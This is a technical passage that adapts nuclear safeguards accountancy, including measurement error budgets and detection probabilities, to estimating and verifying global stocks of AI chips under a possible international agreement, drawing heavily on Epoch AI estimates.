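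*An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system* (Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues, 1981) reported that a study at the Tokai reprocessing plant had concluded that near-real-time accountancy would meet the IAEA's goals for quantity and timeliness. But Tokai was a small plant. Lyman reports that by January 2003 its measured plutonium was 206 kg below the amount estimated to have arrived in spent fuel, and that this shortfall was nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium processed there since 1977. These figures imply a total of roughly 7 tonnes in 25 years, less than Rokkasho was designed to produce in one year.

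At Rokkasho's scale, a month's throughput is about 667 kg of plutonium. With a 1 per cent uncertainty, sigma-MUF for the month would be 6.7 kg, before adding the errors in measuring the plutonium left in the equipment. The chance of detecting a sudden 8 kg loss would rise from 6 to 33 per cent. But a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each month would mean a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year, if the months were independent. Keeping the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent would reduce the chance of detecting the loss to about 8 per cent.

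Seals, cameras and process monitoring would therefore have to provide most of the system's ability to detect a loss. If the annual balance has a 6 per cent chance of detecting a loss and the other measures fail independently of it, they need a combined detection probability of about 95 per cent to bring the whole system to 95 per cent. No formula like the one for MUF gives the probability that a camera will record a diversion, because it depends on whether inspectors have thought of the route and whether the equipment works. The defenders are right that a small detection probability for MUF does not mean a small probability for the whole system, but they still have to show that the other measures are good enough.

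Automation can help or hinder safeguards. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that remote handling might make nuclear material less accessible for verification. Planners at Rokkasho faced such questions from the start. According to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, no model existed for safeguarding a plant of that size when discussions with the IAEA began in 1988, and an international forum spent the next four years developing recommendations.

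A case that Lyman describes shows how hard it can be to resolve a discrepancy. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck in the glove boxes, but the instrument for measuring that powder had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was probably still there, the measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator replaced the glove boxes and recovered the powder, at a cost of $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

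The other case was a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. A broken feed pipe released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium before anyone identified the leak in 2005. The plant's safeguards department gave the first warning when it noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. Accountancy therefore revealed a leak that other instruments had missed, but only about eight months after it began. The operator had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at Thorp.

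## What is uncertain in a balance of AI chips

AI chips are separate items with serial numbers, so a warehouse of them resembles a store of sealed plutonium cans. An inspector with access could count them, and the balance should close exactly. Outsiders have to estimate how many chips exist from company accounts, factory capacity and customs records, and these estimates have random and systematic errors much like those in a bulk plant's measurements.

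### The balance equation for chips

For one company or country over one period, the chip balance is:

gap = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − closing stock

The gap corresponds to MUF, so a positive gap means chips are missing from the declared closing stock. In a balance for the whole world, imports and exports cancel, and the closing stock is the sum of what all owners declare.

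Journalists have found one gap of this kind. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems). Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. If Megaspeed started with none and neither exported nor retired any, then:

gap = 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs

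*Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The size of the gap is not enough to determine where they went. Under the report's model, it is possible that none of them reached China, where American export controls restrict their sale.

If smuggled chips did reach China and their owners hid them, they would leave no gap in China's own balance. They would be missing from both the recorded imports and the declared closing stock, so the two omissions would cancel. To find them, an inspector would need a balance for the place they left or for the whole world.

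### Production from revenue and price

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts from the quarterly revenue for computing hardware, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an average price. The prices come from press reports and analysts:

| Chip | Year | Price range |
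|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 ("Hopper" generation) | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| GB200 ("Blackwell" generation) | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 (later Blackwell version) | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips. At the GB200 prices, that would buy between 262,000 and 333,000 GPUs.

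The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38 per cent more than the GPUs alone. Dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip therefore overcounts the chips in every server sold.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales outside China through October of that year. The table compares his figures with the model's. The last row counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the factor implied by Epoch AI's smuggling figures.

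| | Model (millions) | Nvidia's figure (millions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.30 | 4.0 | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 | 3.0 | −15% |
| All GPUs | 6.84 | 7.0 | −2% |
| H100-equivalents | 10.7 | 11.5 | −7% |

The total number of GPUs agrees well because the errors for the two generations have opposite signs. This would happen if the model assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. The errors cancel less in H100-equivalents because each missing Blackwell counts for more than each extra Hopper.

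The problem of dividing revenue among products recurs whenever Nvidia launches a new chip. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres, nearly as much as in all of fiscal 2025. Nearly $20 billion came from the Vera Rubin platform, which was in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Analysts have little evidence yet of what customers pay for the platform. Nvidia also reported strong demand for Vera CPUs sold on their own, and dividing the revenue from these by the price of a GPU would wrongly count them as GPUs.

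Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so these chips have no market price to divide by. For Google's chips, called TPUs, Epoch AI estimates the manufacturing cost and adds the profit margin of Broadcom, which supplies them. This gives a price of $9,800 to $14,700 for the seventh-generation TPU. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimated 441,000 TPUs, with a 90 per cent interval of 261,000 to 628,000. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments had reached about 800,000 by the third quarter.

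Estimates of Amazon's Trainium2 stock show how large the errors can be. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from the size of Amazon's data centres that the company had 2.5 million of these chips. In February, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The published version of the model now gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so the disclosed number is near the bottom of the range.

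### Production from wafers, packaging and memory

An analyst can also work forwards from the factory. Manufacturers print chips on round silicon wafers and cut each wafer into rectangular dies. They then package the working dies together with memory. For a chip with one die:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

The yields are the fractions of dies that work and of chips that are packaged successfully. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each, and 97 per cent of packaging succeeds. Epoch AI gives typical die yields of 50 to 85 per cent for the most advanced processes. At 50 per cent the factory makes 291,000 chips, and at 85 per cent it makes 495,000. The range for one known design would be narrower, but an error in its yield would still affect the count from every wafer.

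The number of wafers is uncertain too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, reports revenue from each manufacturing process, and Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price per wafer. For TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the result was 4 to 13 per cent higher than an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in every quarter of 2025. Random errors would probably have made the result lower in at least one quarter. A wafer price that was too low all year would explain the pattern, and Epoch AI suggests its fixed price as one possible cause. The differences do not cancel over the year, so the annual total is still 8 per cent higher.

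The supply of advanced wafers also sets only a loose limit on AI chip production, because most of them go into phones and other products. The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025. If they secretly obtained another 1 per cent of TSMC's supply, they could make about a tenth more AI chips.

The other two inputs, packaging and memory, give tighter limits. The same four designers used about 87 per cent of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging technology that joins dies and memory in nearly all high-end AI chips. The remaining 13 per cent would be enough for about 15 per cent more chips of the same kinds. The four also bought about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value.

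That remainder, like MUF, is a small difference between large numbers. Analysts put CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily, the total for 2025 was between 600,000 and 690,000 wafers. If the four designers used 560,000, the remainder was between 40,000 and 130,000. An uncertainty of 7 per cent either way in capacity therefore makes the highest estimate of the remainder about three times the lowest. On another page, Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity at over 90 per cent instead of 87, which would reduce the remainder by at least a quarter.

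Epoch AI enters the remainder in a row called "Other", so the shares always add up to 100 per cent, as they do when waste is calculated by subtraction. A sudden change in the remainder can still be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, "Other" rose to 36 per cent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million memory stacks in December, worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion. In the next quarter, "Other" fell to 15 per cent.

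### Chips that nobody has sold

Revenue does not include unsold chips in the maker's warehouse. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI adds to its estimate of components used. If an inspector took the book figure from sales but counted the warehouse in the closing stock, the balance would show 700,000 more chips than it should. That excess, roughly equal in computing power to 700,000 H100s, would be enough to hide all the chips smuggled to China, according to the median estimate.

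Timing causes a similar problem. Chip designers sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or over 800,000 in an average month, so a month is too large a gap between the dates of a balance's two sides. But Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, and Amazon's figure of 1.4 million appears to describe early February. If the accountant uses the right date in the next period, the error from mismatched dates reverses, as a mistake in a plant's year-end inventory does.

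### Chinese production

Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, publishes no sales figures for its Ascend chips. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis), with the investment firm Bernstein at 700,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000 and converts this to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

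That interval looks too narrow. Even if all 200,000 chips in the Commerce Department's figure were the more powerful model, they would be only about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would explain the difference. If that guess is wrong, the true figure could be far outside the interval.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, reported that it sold 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,204 small chips for other devices, leaving about 110,000 AI chips. An estimate based on a reported count is much less uncertain than one based on revenue, although the estimate of the small chips also depends on an earlier subtraction.

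### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

To add up different chip models, an analyst multiplies the number of each by a conversion factor. Epoch AI's factor is a chip's specified 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, so a seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Each chip model's factor, its performance relative to an H100, plays the same role as a plant's nominal plutonium concentration, so an error in it affects every chip of that model. Published ratings of Huawei's 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its factor could be off by almost a fifth. Epoch AI counts Cambricon's main chip as 0.26 of an H100, based on an 8-bit rating. Comparing a reported 16-bit rating with the H100's 16-bit rating would give about 0.35.

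Much of the error in a conversion factor cancels if the same factor applies to both sides of the balance. If a country's books list 100,000 of a chip and its owners declare 98,000, an error in the factor affects only the difference of 2,000. An inspector should therefore compare counts model by model and convert only the differences. The error does not cancel in this way if one side comes from an estimate of total computing power or electricity use.

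Even a correct rating may not indicate how useful a chip is to its owner. In a November 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips also affect performance. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore have quite different capabilities.

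### Trade records

Customs records should supply the import and export terms, but they use broad product codes. World Trade Atlas, a website that analyses trade data, warns that the codes for processors and computers do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary ones. A server that passes through two countries can also appear in the import records of both, so an analyst has to subtract the re-export.

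Epoch AI combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where chips end up. By this estimate, since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead adds up known computer clusters and puts the American share at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent.

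The two sources cover different dates and different chips, so they need not agree. But 5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be about a million. Counts of clusters also miss anything their owners don't disclose. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes the Chinese figures in such data as lower-bound estimates.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's report of April 2026 gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It combines two methods and puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

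The first starts from chips that left legitimate channels. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in two cases. The model then allows for false allegations, chips that never arrived and cases that nobody has discovered:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The last term, the detection rate, matters most. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60. Actual smuggling would be eight times as large at a detection rate of 10 per cent as at 80 per cent. The method's median estimate is 530,000.

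The second method starts from the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the market. For 2024, the ranges are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The median estimate is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Two earlier estimates give lower totals. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended their figure to 2025.

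| Estimate | 2024 (H100-equivalents) | 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none |
| ChinaTalk | used the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

These three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, the error affects all three, and averaging them would not remove it.

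The two methods in Epoch AI's report also share some cases. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions and acknowledges that this narrows the interval and raises the median. If both methods share an error, the combined interval is too narrow.

Newer evidence gives little reason to expect a smaller total. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

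### Retirements and failures

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, but for simplicity it does not subtract retired or failed chips from its totals. The totals are therefore closer to the number of chips sold since 2022 than to the number now in use.

Uncertainty about how long chips last makes little difference so far, because most chips are new. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Three years is four doublings, so with steady growth one-sixteenth of all the computing power sold to date would be more than three years old. The share older than six years would be below half a per cent. Choosing the wrong lifetime therefore changes the total by about 6 per cent at most. If sales doubled every two years instead, the share older than three years would be 35 per cent, and retirements would become one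 of the largest uncertainties.

Failures are harder to estimate from revenue. If a maker replaces a faulty chip under warranty, it has produced two chips and sold one. An inspector who has serial numbers can match the failed chip with its replacement.

An owner can also use false retirements to hide chips. If it moves 10,000 chips to a secret site and records them as scrapped, the balance still closes. A plant operator can hide plutonium the same way, by recording waste that does not exist. Inspectors would have to see the scrapped chips or witness their destruction.

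### Declared stocks

No declared stock covers the whole world, so the closing stock in today's public data is another estimate. Epoch AI infers who owns Nvidia's chips from capital spending, comments to investors and analysts' estimates, and a significant minority of the chips belong to unidentified "Other" owners. The closing stock estimate comes partly from the same sales figures as the production term.

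A real declaration would be far more precise. If an owner lists 100,000 serial numbers, an inspector can check a random sample, and scanning a number twice or missing a rack would change the count by only a few chips. Declarations from a few owners would cover most of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

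A precise list of chips can still be false, because it may omit a building or include chips that the owner has already sold. The standard deviation of the balance does not account for these errors. Checking a sample of the listed serial numbers would expose invented entries, but it would not find a chip that was never on the list.

### Which chips share an error

For chips, the effect of an error depends on how many units rely on the same assumption.

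| Source of error | Published range | What it affects | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of a GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | Every GB200 in the estimate | Systematic |
| Die yield | 50–85% across designs | Every chip of one design until the yield changes | Short-term systematic |
| CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month | Estimated packaging for the whole year | Systematic |
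| Rating of the Huawei 910B | 280–400 trillion operations per second | Every 910B | Long-term systematic |
| Detection rate for smuggling | 10–80% | The whole estimate based on diversion | Long-term systematic |
| Chip lifetime | 3–6 years | All older chips | Long-term systematic |
| Miscount of a shipment | none found | That shipment only | Random |

Random errors mostly cancel in a large total, but systematic errors do not. If a maker ships five million chips in 1,000 consignments and randomly miscounts each by about 50, the total has a standard deviation of about 1,600 chips. If an analyst instead estimates the total by dividing revenue by an assumed price that is 10 per cent too high, the estimate is about 455,000 chips too low.

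The price error could be short-term or long-term. Epoch AI uses a new price range for Hopper chips each year, which resembles recalibrating an instrument. But if the press reports behind every year's range leave out discounts for large customers, the same error affects every year. Treating each year's price as independent would then understate the uncertainty in the total.

The upper limit of the smuggling estimate is more than five times its lower limit. This range is far too wide for the IAEA manual's approximations, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation.

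### When the estimate depends on the declaration

A production estimate can check a maker's declaration only if it is independent of that declaration. Epoch AI's estimate for Hopper chips is only partly independent.

Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimated the revenue at about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be about 5 million GPUs, a million more than Huang said. Press reports from 2024 and 2025 also suggested prices in the low to mid $20,000s. Epoch AI raised its price ranges for those years, partly because of Huang's statement and partly because the revenue may include servers. With the higher ranges, its model's estimate was 4.3 million GPUs.

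This is reasonable for someone who wants the best estimate of how many chips exist. Servers, cheaper chips and rounding could explain the difference, and there is no particular reason to think Nvidia understated its sales. But the agreement between 4.3 and 4 million is weak evidence that the disclosure is correct, because the disclosure helped produce that agreement.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let x be an independent estimate, d the declared number and w the weight that an analyst gives to the declaration. Then:

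adjusted estimate = (1 − w)x + wd

gap = adjusted estimate − d = (1 − w)(x − d)

Suppose a maker produces 5 million chips and declares 4 million. An independent estimate gives 5 million, with a standard deviation of 0.5 million. The gap is 1 million, or two standard deviations, which is above the usual cut-off of 1.645. If the analyst moves the estimate halfway towards the declaration, the gap shrinks to 0.5 million. An inspector who still uses a standard deviation of 0.5 million would then find a gap of one standard deviation, which is below the cut-off. If the analyst moves the estimate all the way to the declaration (w = 1), the gap is always zero.

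The adjustment also halves the error in the gap, to 0.25 million, so an inspector who knew the exact weight could recover the original result. But an analyst who raises a price range by judgement has not used one. It is better to publish the estimate from before the disclosure alongside the adjusted one. Epoch AI did this for Trainium2, so readers can see that the earlier figure was 1.8 times too high.

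The factory estimate is only partly independent. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* presents the comparison with component supply as a check on its chip sales figures. The supply data come from other companies, but the demand estimate is based on the same sales figures that are being checked. If these were 15 per cent too high in 2025, the chips would have needed about all the available CoWoS capacity, so a larger error would have been obvious. If the sales figures are too low, the missing chips are counted under "Other". The check therefore works best against overestimates, while an inspector looking for hidden chips is worried about underestimates.

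### Could such a balance support an agreement?

Suppose that governments agreed to limit or register AI chips, and inspectors had to find a hidden stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes this as roughly 3 per cent of the world's computing power and comparable to what the AI company xAI had at the end of 2025. Under the detection formula for MUF, the standard deviation could be at most about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of the world's stock, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detection with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The price range for a GB200 alone corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 per cent, if that range is a 90 per cent interval.

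Sceptics can therefore argue, with evidence, that public estimates are much too coarse. The first Trainium2 estimate was nearly double the disclosed number, and estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four. The countries and companies with the most to hide also publish the least. Better price data from Nvidia would not help estimate the output of a Chinese factory that reports nothing.

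The argument for a balance of AI chips is that inspectors working under an agreement would not have to rely on public estimates. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95 per cent of the world's most advanced wafer capacity, and almost all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could compare TSMC's deliveries with the number of chips the designer received, much as nuclear accountants compare shippers' and receivers' figures. A designer that hid 100,000 chips would also have to explain the missing dies, memory stacks and packaging. If the packaging plant registered each chip's serial number, accountants could count the chips instead of estimating their number from prices and yields.

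Inspectors could also look for electricity use. If the 660,000 hidden H100-equivalents were all H100s, rated at 700 watts each, they would draw about 460 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the total would be about 920 megawatts. That much power use would be hard to hide at one site but much easier to hide across 100. Newer chips also need less power for the same computing.

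A balance drawn up from today's public data could reveal only a very large breach, as sceptics rightly say. A register at the packaging plant would solve most of the measurement problem for new chips, but it would not cover undeclared factories or chips already in circulation. The owners of chips already in circulation would have to declare an opening stock, which nobody could check against a reliable production record.

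Chips made before registration matter less if the agreement lets production keep growing. If production kept doubling every nine months, then after three years these chips would account for only about 6 per cent of all computing power ever sold. If the agreement stopped or sharply limited production, a hidden stock from before the agreement would remain a significant share of the total until the chips wore out. The strictest agreements would therefore depend most on the estimate of old chips, which is the least reliable term in the balance.

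## A worked error budget for AI chips

The formulas for sigma-MUF also work for chips, once each term of the balance has a random and a systematic error. The hypothetical balance below covers one country for one year, in thousands of chips, and leaves out imports for simplicity.

| Term | Amount | Random error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared opening stock | 4,000 | none | 0.5% |
| Production | 3,000 (20 lines of 150) | 10% per line | 8% |
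| Exports | 500 (10 lines of 50) | 10% per line | 5% |
| Retirements | 200 | none | 30% |
| Declared closing stock | 6,200 | none | 0.5% |

gap = 4,000 + 3,000 − 500 − 200 − 6,200 = 100

A line is one entry in the estimate, such as one chip model in one quarter. A shared error is a long-term systematic error. The two stock counts have the same shared error because the same people do both counts in the same way.

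### The budget line by line

As in a nuclear plant, random errors are squared and then added, while amounts that share an error are added with their signs and then squared.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, shared | (0.08 × 3,000)² | 57,600 | 86.4% |
| Production, random | 20 × (0.10 × 150)² | 4,500 | 6.7% |
| Retirements, shared | (0.30 × 200)² | 3,600 | 5.4% |
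| Exports, shared | (0.05 × 500)² | 625 | 0.9% |
| Exports, random | 10 × (0.10 × 50)² | 250 | 0.4% |
| Stock counts, shared | (0.005 × (4,000 − 6,200))² | 121 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 66,696 | |

Sigma is the square root of 66,696, or about 258 thousand chips. The shared production error alone would give 240 thousand. Sigma is 8.6 per cent of the year's production, whereas the mixed-oxide plant in the IAEA manual has a sigma-MUF of 0.21 per cent of its input.

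With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 258 thousand = 425 thousand chips, so the gap of 100 thousand would not raise an alarm. By the detection formula, about 850 thousand chips would have to be missing for a 95 per cent chance of an alarm.

An accountant who treated the shared production and export errors as random would get a sigma of about 107 and a cut-off of 176. Measurement error alone would then set off the alarm about 25 per cent of the time. Splitting production into 200 lines of 15 instead of 20 lines of 150, with the same percentage errors, would reduce sigma only from 258 to 250.

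Inspectors have other ways to find 850,000 chips. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). If the missing chips were all H100s, they would fill 85 data centres of that size. The balance is therefore most useful against an owner who spreads chips over many small sites, and even then only if the total is very large.

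### What published error sizes would change

The percentages in the budget are assumptions, but published estimates give some idea of whether they are realistic. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval for most chip models in each quarter. For the third quarter of 2024, it estimates sales of 791,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000, which corresponds to a relative standard deviation of about 10 per cent. For Google's TPU v5e chip, the estimate is 358,000 and the interval is 216,000 to 535,000, which corresponds to about 28 per cent.

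These intervals do not separate random from shared errors, which makes a large difference to the uncertainty of a year's total. Epoch AI's four quarterly estimates for H100s and H200s in 2024 add up to 2.67 million. The standard deviation of that total would be about 130,000 if the quarterly errors were independent and about 260,000 if they were fully shared.

The price range gives a rough way to split them. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $25,000 to $32,000 for these chips throughout 2024. If we treat this range as a 90 per cent interval, the shared error is about 7.5 per cent, which leaves about 6 per cent for everything else. Some of the rest is probably shared too, such as any error in the fraction of revenue that comes from complete servers.

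Other chips are harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, or a standard deviation of about 25 per cent. The hypothetical budget has a combined error of only 13 per cent per line. Here is the effect of different production errors on sigma, with everything else unchanged:

| Production error | Sigma (thousands) | Missing chips for 95% detection (thousands) |
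|---|---|---|
| 10% random, 8% shared (the budget) | 258 | 850 |
| 6% random, 7.5% shared (H100s and H200s in 2024) | 239 | 785 |
| 25% in all, split in the budget's proportions | 491 | 1,620 |
| 25%, all shared | 753 | 2,480 |

So the budget is about right for a country that makes chips like Nvidia's and optimistic for most others.

The price estimate for a new chip can also be off by more than its interval suggests. Epoch AI's estimates for three earlier TPUs closely match those of one semiconductor research firm. For the seventh generation, the firm estimated about $8,000, but Epoch AI's median was $12,000 and the lower end of its range was $9,800. Dividing the same revenue by $8,000 instead of $12,000 would give 50 per cent more chips.

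The errors in the other terms affect sigma less. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 per cent. Replacing both export errors in the budget with one shared error of 11 per cent would raise sigma only from 258 to 262.

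### An opening stock built from past production

Where no owner has declared an opening stock, an analyst can estimate one by adding up past production, but the estimate will probably have the same errors as the estimate of new production. If the same 8 per cent error affects both, the signed total is 7,000 instead of 3,000:

(0.08 × 7,000)² = 313,600

The closing count no longer has an opening count to offset it, so it contributes (0.005 × 6,200)² = 961 to the variance. With the other terms unchanged, sigma rises to about 569, and 95 per cent detection requires about 1,870 thousand missing chips. These figures leave out the random error of the past production estimates, which would add only about 5 to sigma if the old lines resembled the new ones.

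A declared opening stock gives a smaller sigma, but an opening stock estimated from past production can reveal chips hidden before the year began. Suppose an owner hid 500 thousand chips before then and falsely left them out of both the declared opening stock and the closing stock. With the declared opening stock, the hidden chips create no gap, so the chance of an alarm stays at the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The estimate from past production includes them, which increases the gap by 500 thousand and raises the chance of an alarm to about 22 per cent.

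The same problem arises worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and the rest to other owners, some known and some not. A shared error of 8 per cent in the 20.2 million would be 1.6 million chips, and 5.3 million chips would have to be missing for a 95 per cent chance of detection, which is more than the 4.5 million left untraced.

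An analyst could get a much smaller sigma by estimating the closing stock from the same production figures. In the hypothetical balance, most of the 8 per cent error would cancel and sigma would fall to about 114. But the estimated closing stock would include any hidden chips, so hiding them would leave no gap in the balance. Epoch AI's ownership estimates have this limitation because they build on its sales figures.

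### When to simulate instead

Large errors are often skewed, in which case a cut-off of 1.645 sigma no longer gives a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Most chip estimates are also products or quotients. The budget's 8 per cent production error is near the IAEA manual's limit for approximating such results, and the 30 per cent error in retirements is far beyond it.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, usually suits such errors better than a normal one. The quantity can never be negative, and an estimate is as likely to be 1.5 times too high as 1.5 times too low. The reciprocal of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal, which helps when an analyst divides revenue by an uncertain price.

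The choice of distribution matters for Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A normal distribution centred on 660,000 with an interval of the same width would give a 5 per cent chance that the number of smuggled chips was negative. A lognormal distribution has a mean of about 755,000, well above the median, because it includes a small chance of a very large number.

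Epoch AI switched its AMD and TPU price models to lognormal distributions in January 2026, which it already used for Nvidia. The change had only a minor effect on its medians and intervals.

A simulation of the chip balance has six steps:

1. Turn each 90 per cent interval into a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale: s = ln(upper limit ÷ lower limit) ÷ 3.29. For a factor of 1.5 either way, s is 0.246.
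2. For each shared error, draw one number z from a standard normal distribution and calculate the factor exp(s × z). Apply this one factor to every line that shares the error.
3. Draw a separate factor for the random error of each line.
4. Multiply the assumed true amounts by their factors and calculate the gap, with no chips missing.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and sort the gaps from smallest to largest. The 9,500th is the cut-off for 5 per cent false alarms.
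6. Run the simulation again with, say, 850 thousand chips missing from the closing stock. The share of gaps above the cut-off is the detection probability.

Epoch AI also uses 10,000 draws in its model of chip components. That is enough here, because sampling error would leave the cut-off's true false-alarm rate between about 4.6 and 5.4 per cent.

Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. Epoch AI's smuggling model divides 2025 into three periods: before, during and after an American ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Drawing the periods independently would have understated the uncertainty in the year's total, so the model applies one shared factor, with an s of 0.5, to all three. For three equal periods, this gives the total a relative standard deviation of 53 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for three independent factors of the same size.

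Some inputs also constrain each other. If an analyst assigns too much of Nvidia's revenue to one chip, less is left for the others, so the simulation should draw the revenue shares jointly so that they add up to 100 per cent. The hypothetical budget omits this constraint and may overstate the random production error as a result.

The world's supply of components limits how many chips can be made, so it provides a check on Epoch AI's draws. For 2025, almost none of the draws required more advanced packaging than the world's supply, but about 5 per cent required more high-bandwidth memory than existed. Many impossible draws would suggest that the production estimate was too high or the supply estimate too low.

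Simulation would change little for the budget as it stands. The cut-off would rise from 425 to about 455, and keeping it at 425 would give about 6 per cent false alarms instead of 5. The difference is larger if production has a shared error of a factor of 1.5 either way. With that error alone, the estimate of 3,000 could easily be anywhere from 2,000 to 4,500, and the correct cut-off is 1,500. Using 1.645 standard deviations would set the cut-off at only about 1,230 and give about 8 per cent false alarms.

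### What would reduce sigma most

Factory output records would help most if the opening stock is a declared count. The table compares these records with audited yields and perfect stock counts for both versions of the opening stock.

| Improvement | Sigma with declared opening stock | Sigma with estimated opening stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 258 | 569 |
| Stock counts without any error | 258 | 568 |
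| Audited yields for this year's production | 188 | 453 |
| Factory output records for this year's production | 70 | 329 |

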